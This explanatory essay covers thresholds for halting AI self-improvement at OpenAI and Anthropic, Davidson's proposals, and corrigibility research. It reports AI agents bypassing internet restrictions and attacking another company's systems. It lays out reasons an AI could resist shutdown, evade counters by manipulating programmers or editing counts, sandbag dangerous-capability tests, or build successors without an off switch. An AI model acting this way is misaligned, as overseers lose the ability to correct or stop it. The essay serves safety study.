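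OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research, shown by either of two signs. The first is an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists. The second is that, for several months, each generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. It fears that at this pace new risks could appear faster than its staff could find and deal with them.

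OpenAI's response to crossing the threshold is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If OpenAI had already specified those safeguards, it might cross the threshold without stopping. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, argues that this threshold triggers too late, that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, and that nobody can measure the quantity it depends on. The critique estimates that roughly three years of progress would occur before the halt. This is slightly too high if the pace stays at five times normal, since six months would then produce two and a half years of progress. But the critique also expects the pace to keep rising, to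 ten or twenty times normal, and an average of ten times would produce five years of progress. A laboratory that stayed at four times the normal pace would never trigger the halt.

An AI agent that does better research than the best people is meant to serve as an earlier warning. According to the critique, this warning would come too late to act on and OpenAI names no test for such an agent.

The complaint about self-certification is harder to answer. Outside organisations examined GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities before its release, but its system card (the safety report published with a model) listed no outside evaluator for self-improvement. OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge for itself that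 the overall risk had not risen meaningfully.

On measurement, OpenAI defines neither a generation of progress nor "several months". The critique cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly better methods make the main stage of training more efficient. Its 95 percent range is 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold difference. A fivefold speed-up would probably still be detectable despite this uncertainty, but a twofold one could easily be missed. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a lower threshold, which the critique seems to favor.

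In the comments on the post, one reader argued for stopping immediately because each new model makes a later pause harder. The author agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future limit would be more politically acceptable. OpenAI could offer a different defence, that a halt is very expensive and a limit as high as five times will rarely cause a false alarm.

OpenAI says it is still well short of Critical. In September 2026 it said it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist described the growing dangers at the same time and said he hoped the industry would slow down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports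 that OpenAI has been revising the framework since August, so the limit may change.

### Davidson's proposal: danger at three times, a pause at two

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2023 survey of gains without retraining, proposed a lower limit in March 2025 in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. The paper deals with software progress, meaning better training methods, data, prompts and scaffolds rather than more chips. Davidson worries about software progress because little naturally slows it down. A company that needs more chips has to raise money or wait for the next generation of hardware. Its rivals can also tell roughly how many chips it has, but not whether it has found a better algorithm.

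He considers AI very dangerous once it could triple a laboratory's pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. Suppose better methods normally halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability every 12 months. At triple the pace they halve it every four months, or three times a year, and the same model then needs one eighth of the computation. In general, at *m* times the normal pace, the saving after a year is

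2^m

The saving in training computation is fourfold at twice the normal pace, eightfold at three times and 32-fold at five times. Davidson compares an eightfold saving to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training computation, but starting from a far more capable system. He thinks a saving that large would probably take AI that could automate more than three-quarters of the tasks in AI research.

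To leave some margin, he would have laboratories pause when the pace of progress has doubled, unless they already have strong protections. The trigger is three years' worth of progress within 18 months, if AI is plausibly the cause. The 18-month window makes it less likely that a lucky run of discoveries will set off the trigger. Laboratories would check every two months. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough. If the cause is unclear, the laboratory would still pause while it investigates by surveying its staff and running randomised trials in which some people work without the AI.

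If the pace jumps to *a* times normal and stays there, then after *t* months the last 18 months contain *at* + (18 − *t*) months' worth of normal progress. This reaches 36, which triggers the longer rule, when *t* = 18/(*a* − 1). By the same reasoning, the shorter rule triggers after 6/(*a* − 1) months. The table treats the baselines as the same, although Davidson's is 2020 to 2023 and OpenAI's is 2024.

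| Pace after the jump | Davidson, three years in 18 months | Davidson, one year in six months | OpenAI, taking "several" as six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 18 months | 6 months | Never |
| 3 times normal | 9 months | 3 months | Never |
| 5 times normal | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 6 months |

With checks every two months, the alarm could come up to two months later than this. Progress at the pace Davidson considers dangerous could therefore continue for most of a year under his main rule. He recognised that the rule would fail if AI sped up research suddenly, and added a task-based test for that case.

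The test might consist of ten AI research tasks, which a new model attempts on its own with the best available tools. It must be implausible that a model could fail the test and still triple the pace of research, but the test need not measure the size of the speedup. For example, a laboratory might argue that a model unable to do five of the ten tasks will not speed up research much. If the model passes, the laboratory pauses. Staff who think it is a false alarm can run a trial with a small group to measure the model's effect. If they decide to continue, they review the decision every month for six months and set another test that would make them pause. Yudkowsky's counter had no such rules for resuming.

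To continue without a pause, a laboratory would need security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its weights, confidence that a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) was not corrupting the development of later models, and an independent organisation's approval for its most important decisions. Davidson suggests, with less emphasis, that laboratories commit to a speed limit on their progress, with an exception if keeping to it would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

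### Twice the pace, at Anthropic

Anthropic set its threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and says it has reached that threshold. Only acceleration due to AI doing the research counts, so a laboratory that progressed faster only because it had bought more chips would not meet the threshold.

In May 2026, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's February report on AI-accelerated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with coarsely graded questions, and METR thought it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the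 company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR also spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

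Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own caveats, that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, an earlier estimate of 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was lower because it left out the newest internal models.

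METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively puts AI's share at about 80 percent. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone gives

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the old pace

This rough calculation, which is not METR's, puts Anthropic slightly below its own threshold. The overall speed-up would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to account for a doubling. The overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so this small difference hardly matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had crossed the threshold.

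Employees' estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but the estimates may still be consistent with a doubling. If half the time between models is spent waiting for experiments, training runs and decisions, doing the rest twelve times as fast would make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast.

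Anthropic has a more direct measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company estimates that this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, although its own models made the ratings. In one extrapolation quoted by thezvi, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend covers only part of a year, so it is a weak basis for such a forecast. METR heard from staff that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people.

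Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote in reply that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, and so increase the risk METR is worried about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument, but it means that a laboratory has more reason to hide the evidence as it gets better at accelerating its research.

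On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. This is compatible with the announcement, which was about the company as a whole. A forecast avoids some of the delay shown in the table above, but is harder for outsiders to verify than a measurement.

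Meeting the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to stop. Earlier versions of its safety policy pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that a new version had dropped the pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework and Davidson's speed limit also allow for a less careful rival. The reasoning is that if only the most careful company stops, the others will overtake it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a rule that applies only to a company with a significant lead will seldom apply.

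### Human approval

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, proposed a different kind of limit. Under their red line, an AI system may improve itself or another AI only if people have explicitly approved the change and help to make it. Applying this rule does not require estimating the pace of research. A laboratory where people still direct the research and approve each training run would comply, even if it progressed five times faster than before.

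*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would require. A manager might sign off on a training run that AI agents had planned, programmed and tested, with little idea of what was in it. Such approval would be as nominal as that of Yudkowsky's programmer, who could clear 40,000 improvements by pressing a button.

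Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies and policy groups in several countries. It recommends four safeguards, two of which a developer should have by the time AI agents automate most of its research and engineering:

1. Its staff should thoroughly understand the details that matter for safety in how the company trains and tests its systems, even when AI does the work.
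2. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computers, for example by starting a training run without permission.

The developer needs the other two by the time AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic abilities with little computation and little human help:

3. It should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
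4. Its security should be strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

A laboratory has reached the first of these stages if losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than losing half its software engineers and researchers. If AI makes Anthropic progress 1.8 times as fast, losing it would slow progress by about 44 percent. Losing half the staff would probably slow progress by less than half, because the remaining staff would each have twice as much computing power. By this rough comparison, which is not in the paper, Anthropic was near the first stage in late 2026 and may have passed it.

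The second, more demanding stage would require AI agents to reach abilities that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to reach these abilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues think this may never happen.

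They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started only when it reached a threshold would be far too late. The thresholds are deadlines for having the safeguards ready.

### What stopped in 2026

In 2026, both companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons.

| Company and month | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
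|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | A security incident and evidence of dangerous hacking ability |
| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests by outsiders and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | It followed security incidents during testing |
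| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No fixed end | A breach of the limits on internet access during training |
| OpenAI, September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to raise safety standards |

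On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet the company's stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a July incident in which the company's agents attacked another company's systems, and to separate evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the closest thing in 2026 to a halt triggered by a model's ability, although the ability was hacking rather than self-improvement.

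The episode also shows how the framework's halt works in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with safeguards, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. If OpenAI treated a Critical finding on self-improvement the same way, development would continue once the company judged its safeguards sufficient. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computation.

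Accounts differ on which incident or incidents prompted the September pause. OpenAI's report described an agent that had bypassed a restriction on internet access during training a few days before the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI could judge.

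By November, the company had made some of its controls automatic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, or from there to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop is triggered by a breach of containment, so it would not stop a model that improved very quickly while staying inside its limits.

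Anthropic's pause in November is different because, at least officially, no incident or threshold prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models before pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In the announcement, Amodei also called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

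He considers six weeks substantial when competitors are so close. However, the company delayed only pretraining, and research that continues in the meantime can recover part of the loss. If a laboratory's methods halve the computation it needs every six months, a training run that starts six weeks late needs about 15 percent less computation for the same result. The delay didn't seem to worry investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although share prices can move for many reasons on a single day.

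In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that voluntary steps like this one do not make up for the harm Anthropic does by taking part in the race. Amodei's strategy is to stay among the leaders and set an example that others will copy. thezvi objects that competitors also copy the speed, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

### Proof before the next step

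Amodei now wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day, 30 November. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants every leading developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each threshold. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough.

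These proposals stop development at each threshold until the developer shows that it is safe to continue, whereas a circuit breaker lets development continue until somebody shows that it has become too fast. Stopping at thresholds avoids months of waiting to confirm a speed-up, but somebody still has to know where the next threshold is before a model crosses it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a wide gap between the level of ability that staff must report and the level that stops work. A laboratory that tests only for the level that stops work may not notice that a model is close to it.

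OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, and combining it with other tests. Perplexity usually changes smoothly as models grow, unlike many benchmark scores, which stay at zero until a task suddenly becomes possible. But it mostly reflects pretraining. Much of the advance in the reasoning models of 2024 came from later training, which can make a model far better at solving problems but no better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based on perplexity alone could have missed that advance.

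## When the system understands the safeguard

Every trigger described so far relies on the AI not interfering with it. Eurisko might have damaged a halt by accident, but it could not have worked out what the halt was for. A more capable system might work that out, so Yudkowsky meant the plain-code counter only for primitive systems. He thought that once an AI could notice that something had shut it down for eight hours, and consider whether that was bad, its own goals had to include a reason to cooperate.

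### Why a halt gets in the way of almost any goal

Suppose an AI has the job of curing a disease. It has a 90 percent chance of success if it keeps running and no chance if it stops. If there is a 30 percent chance that a circuit breaker will halt it first, its overall chance of success is 63 percent, and disabling the circuit breaker would raise this to 90. The AI needs no fear of death to prefer the second plan. It only has to compare the two and choose the one that more often ends in a cure. (An AI "wants" something, in the sense used here, if its goals rank that outcome higher. This implies nothing about feelings.)

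Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly every goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because continuing to run helps it achieve the goal. The same reasoning applies to milder safeguards. An AI that is allowed to keep working but not to improve itself will usually do its job less well, so it has a reason to get around the restriction. A frozen system that loses its notes after every task has a reason to leave some where its next run will find them.

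*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists ways a capable system could get around a shutdown button. It could disable the code behind the button, physically block the button, manipulate the programmers into not pressing it, or build new agents that have no button. A system could similarly get around the improvements counter by editing the count, persuading a programmer to validate without looking, or moving the real work into a program that has no counter.

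"Corrigibility" calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. The paper argues that blocking a system's bad options one at a time will not make it corrigible. A penalty for deception, for example, gives the system a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. The paper compares this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. It favors building a system that has no incentive to resist correction in the first place.

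The case for this incentive has gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people prefer, so an action that helps one goal may not help them all. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, which gives an AI with such goals a reason to accept shutdown before it causes one. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what is in its mouth but drops it when he asks. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running but still stop on request.

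According to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, as Thorstad restates it, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press. One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself, so the theorem would not apply if a designer could make the agent care about both. Evidence from present models is inconclusive. Some have resisted shutdown in some tests, but clearer instructions have often reduced or removed the resistance.

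A plausible incentive is enough to concern someone designing a safeguard. Nobody can yet read a system's full set of goals from its weights, so a designer who relies on plain code can only hope that those goals are compatible with the halt.

### The cooperative version of 2001

Yudkowsky proposed making the halt one of the AI's own subgoals. In his design, a Friendly AI improves itself because it expects a more capable version to do more good. It also believes that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it do harm, so further growth becomes undesirable once the programmers fall behind.

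In his example, each further step of growth normally has a desirability of +1,000. Once the unvalidated improvements pass the limit at which the counter suspends self-improvement, the desirability falls to −100, so the AI drops any activity whose only purpose is growth. It falls to −10,000 past the limit for a save-and-shutdown. The penalties apply only to further growth, so the AI has no reason to undo the improvements it has already made.

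The −100 penalty is small enough to allow exceptions. An improvement worth 300 because it also fixed a fault in the AI's current work would still have a positive net value under that penalty, but not under the −10,000 penalty.

Yudkowsky doesn't derive these figures, but a simple calculation can reproduce them. Suppose that each step of growth brings a benefit of 1,000 and has a probability p of causing a loss of one million, because of a flaw in the AI's goals that nobody has caught. The step is then worth

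1,000 − 1,000,000 × p

This gives +1,000 when p is zero, −100 when p is 0.11 percent and −10,000 when p is 1.1 percent. The AI can therefore think it is very probably fine and still have good reason to stop. By the second limit, it has tried to stop growing and failed, which is a good reason to trust itself less. That is why p rises tenfold between the two limits, even though the AI has made only 2 percent more improvements.

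This depends on the AI accepting that it may be mistaken about its goals. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats its idea of Friendliness as a hypothesis and the programmers' statements as evidence about it. An AI that treated its current goals as correct by definition would not take a request to stop as evidence that they were wrong.

He thought that a fairly immature AI could accept the programmers' explanation for slowing down, even if it could not have worked out the reasons itself. He believed an AI that could do so would probably have a goal system sound enough to survive a fast rise in capability without the halt. He also doubted that any sensible goal system could justify a permanent delay.

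He allowed the emergency shutdown written in plain code only if the AI could accept it in retrospect. An AI that later found the hidden code should be able to agree that its earlier self had been fallible enough to need it, or at least that the programmers had made an honest mistake.

The cooperative version handles an AI that understands the halt, but it needs part of the goal system to be right already. If the flaw is in the AI's belief that it may be wrong, the AI will have no reason to slow down. The programmers might not notice, because an AI that only claims to hold this belief will behave normally until it reaches the limit.

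### The Bayesian Boundary

Even if the AI does accept correction, its programmers may eventually have nothing new to tell it. If the AI expected a reply with probability p, the reply contains

−log₂ p bits of information

A programmer's "yes" gives an AI one bit of information if the AI considered yes and no equally likely, but only about 0.0014 bits if it was already 99.9 percent sure the answer would be yes. Yudkowsky expected that an AI in a hard takeoff would at some point understand its programmers well enough to anticipate everything they might say. He called this point the Bayesian Boundary, after the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. To reach it, the AI would need only a good model of the few hundred or thousand interacting ideas that, by his estimate, describe a human mind at a high level.

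Beyond the Boundary, the AI learns nothing from being told to stop. Yudkowsky expected that if its programmers would have told it to stop for valid reasons, it would stop before they said so. He admitted that acting on such a prediction would be annoying in a person, because people can't predict each other well enough, but he did not consider it a failure in a superintelligence. He thought almost all of the rules that make a young AI wait would have lapsed by then, because they guard against mistakes that it would no longer make.

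Any halt that relies on the AI waiting has a problem, because an AI that has crossed the Boundary and one that wrongly believes it has look the same from outside, since neither waits for an answer. Yudkowsky recognised that a young AI might overestimate itself, but he argued that an AI would lack the human bias towards overconfidence, so a rule to wait a little longer would leave enough margin for error. He was guessing about systems nobody had built, and his argument may not hold for models that learn from human writing.

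Besides giving people a chance to speak, a halt lets them run tests, read the records and change the code. The results may surprise both the AI and the programmers. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand that guidance might include changes to its code, and that a simulation of the programmers was too uncertain to replace them. But this rule, too, is for an AI that has not yet crossed the Boundary.

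### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the idea that an AI should accept correction because it may be mistaken. In the game, a robot wants whatever a particular human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows how good the action would be. The outcome is worth zero if the robot is switched off.

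Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts immediately, the average result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

The robot would therefore rather switch itself off than act. But it does better still by deferring, because a reliable human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

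0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

This is above zero as long as e is below about 43 percent, so the robot gains by asking even a rather poor judge. (The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake.)

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. In the table, the two values stay at +10 and −20, and only their probabilities change.

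| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Best result without the human | Deferring to a reliable human | Highest error rate at which deferring is still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (switch itself off) | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 (act) | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 (act) | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a human who never makes mistakes. If the human might make a mistake, the robot does better by disabling the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that disabling it is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

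A self-improving AI would tend to move down this table as it learned more about people. The last row is much like the Bayesian Boundary, because a robot that can already predict the human's decision learns nothing from it. Designers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

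It also matters what the robot is uncertain about. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this case by assuming the robot is trying to serve the human's real preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building an AI with that goal is itself a difficult open problem.

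*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will by default treat their goals as settled. It also describes a rival view, from the researcher Paul Christiano, that training an AI to defer and penalising it for avoiding shutdown might make corrigibility stable. If so, the AI might not need the uncertainty about its goals that the off-switch game requires.

An automatic halt raises a further difficulty, because the robot defers only if the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast that choice with a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning. If lightning has a 50 percent chance of stopping the robot regardless of the action's value, waiting to see whether it strikes is worth −1 in the first example, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the robot is 90 percent sure that the action is good, waiting is worth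 3.5 and acting immediately is worth 7.

The improvements counter is not random, but it is a poor guide in the same sense, because the total is weak evidence of whether the next improvement would be good. An AI that reasons like this robot would accept the halt mainly because people might then examine the system and decide whether it should continue. The check before the restart, which the 2001 design left vague, therefore also affects whether the AI cooperates.

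Another limit Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention is that the robot in their game can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision about the switch. If it could learn about them in other ways, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants and then decide for itself whether to stop.

### Utility indifference

Another approach compensates the AI for shutting down and does not require it to doubt its goals. The simplest version offers a fixed reward for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Suppose the AI's normal work is worth 100 to it, the reward is 20, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will press the button. The AI would then give up as much as 8 to prevent the press. If the reward were 200, the AI would want somebody to press the button, and it might do something alarming to make that happen. Both incentives disappear only when the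 reward equals the value of the AI's work, and that value keeps changing.

Utility indifference, a method due to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward to keep the two values equal. Soares and colleagues define the AI's overall utility U as

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody presses it

f = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]

U_N is the value of an outcome under the AI's normal goal, and U_S is its value under a goal of shutting down properly. E is the average value the AI expects from its planned action. If its work is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 20, f is the difference, 80, and the total is 100 whether or not the button is pressed. If the work becomes worth 1,000, f rises to 980, so the totals stay equal and the AI has no reason to use resources to change the chance of a press. After a press, f is fixed, so the AI can increase its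 total only by shutting down properly.

Soares and colleagues wanted a system to meet five conditions. It should shut down when somebody presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Utility indifference fails the fourth condition completely. Suppose an AI on a building site writes the software for the heavy machinery, and making the machines stop on command would reduce its normal work by 1 unit. Whether or not somebody presses the button, it expects 99 units with the stop command and 100 without it. It therefore leaves the command out, because f exactly cancels the loss from having machines that nobody can stop, however large that loss is.

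This failure is especially serious for a self-improving AI, because every rewrite of its code produces a kind of successor. The AI would drop its shutdown behaviour the first time keeping it was even slightly inconvenient. The formula for f puts a minus sign in front of the AI's shutdown goal, and the wiki entry *utility indifference* generally warns against this: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

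The method also gives the AI a reason to do what Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the AI only watches, its expected value is 5. It could also build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. When the AI values its actions, it considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, all of those cases are heads, so its expected value rises to 10.

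An AI like this might take extreme gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed. If it could not reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button for it. Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expected values differently might fix this problem, but that the failure to pass on shutdown behaviour would be harder to fix.

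Later work has not fully settled the matter. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that, according to the paper, it meets every condition except the one about successors, which the paper addresses with an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five conditions across a broad class of environments. This does not rule out agents that make decisions differently. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that regulators should rely on permissions and other external controls that work without the AI's cooperation.

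### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

Utility indifference is a method for making an AI neutral about shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) instead proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal. The AI couldn't easily reach this goal, so it would do useful work as the next best option. If it became dangerously capable, it would be able to shut itself down and would do so.

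Conitzer cites two earlier papers on AI that seeks shutdown. In one, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and maximises its total reward. Death counts as zero because the agent receives no reward after it. They proved that the agent avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. For example, an agent that expects 0.6 per step for ten steps would lose 6 by dying. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, it expects −4 from the same ten steps and does better by dying at once. Subtracting a constant normally doesn't change such an agent's behaviour, but it does here because the value of death stays at zero.

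Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, turned the idea into a safety proposal. They would make shutdown the AI's only final goal and block it with an obstacle that the AI could overcome if it gained a dangerous ability. If the designers are worried about hacking, they lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to somebody who can break a code. An AI that can't hack does useful tasks in exchange for access to the safe, but if it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

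Conitzer's version has two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability gives the AI a quick way out. A simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. One way out of the inner sandbox might be a public website that opens it, or shuts the AI down directly, as soon as the site receives a visit. An AI that gained free access to the web could then reach its goal immediately. An AI able to manipulate people might instead get out by solving a set of puzzles about what other people are thinking, which would be easier than manipulating a real person.

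This design has an advantage over a jump detector. A system that wants to keep running has a reason to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas a shutdown-seeking system has a reason to use every ability it has. The designers also don't have to estimate how fast it is improving. But a shutdown-seeking system also has a reason to develop the abilities they fear. Goldstein and Robinson reply that those abilities are useful for most other goals too, and that this AI would use them only to shut itself down.

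The first problem Conitzer acknowledges is side effects. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off, or spend a long time making preparations. The designers can specify a quick and graceful shutdown, but that is hard to define precisely. The easy button helps because it makes the harmless method the most convenient.

The AI might also behave badly to make people switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding with a slow shutdown, in which the operators cut its computing power so far that it is almost off and can no longer cause trouble. If bad behaviour then leads to shutdown more slowly than doing the work, the incentive disappears. They accept that designing the right environment would be difficult, but think a failure would usually end in a safe shutdown and a chance to try again.

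They also expect that if such an AI builds other AIs to help with its tasks, it will make them seek shutdown too, since it would face the same risk from an unsafe helper as people do. This seems too optimistic. An AI whose only goal is to shut down has no stake in what its helpers do after it shuts down, whereas people have to live with what they build. This would be a serious weakness in a laboratory that uses each model to build the next.

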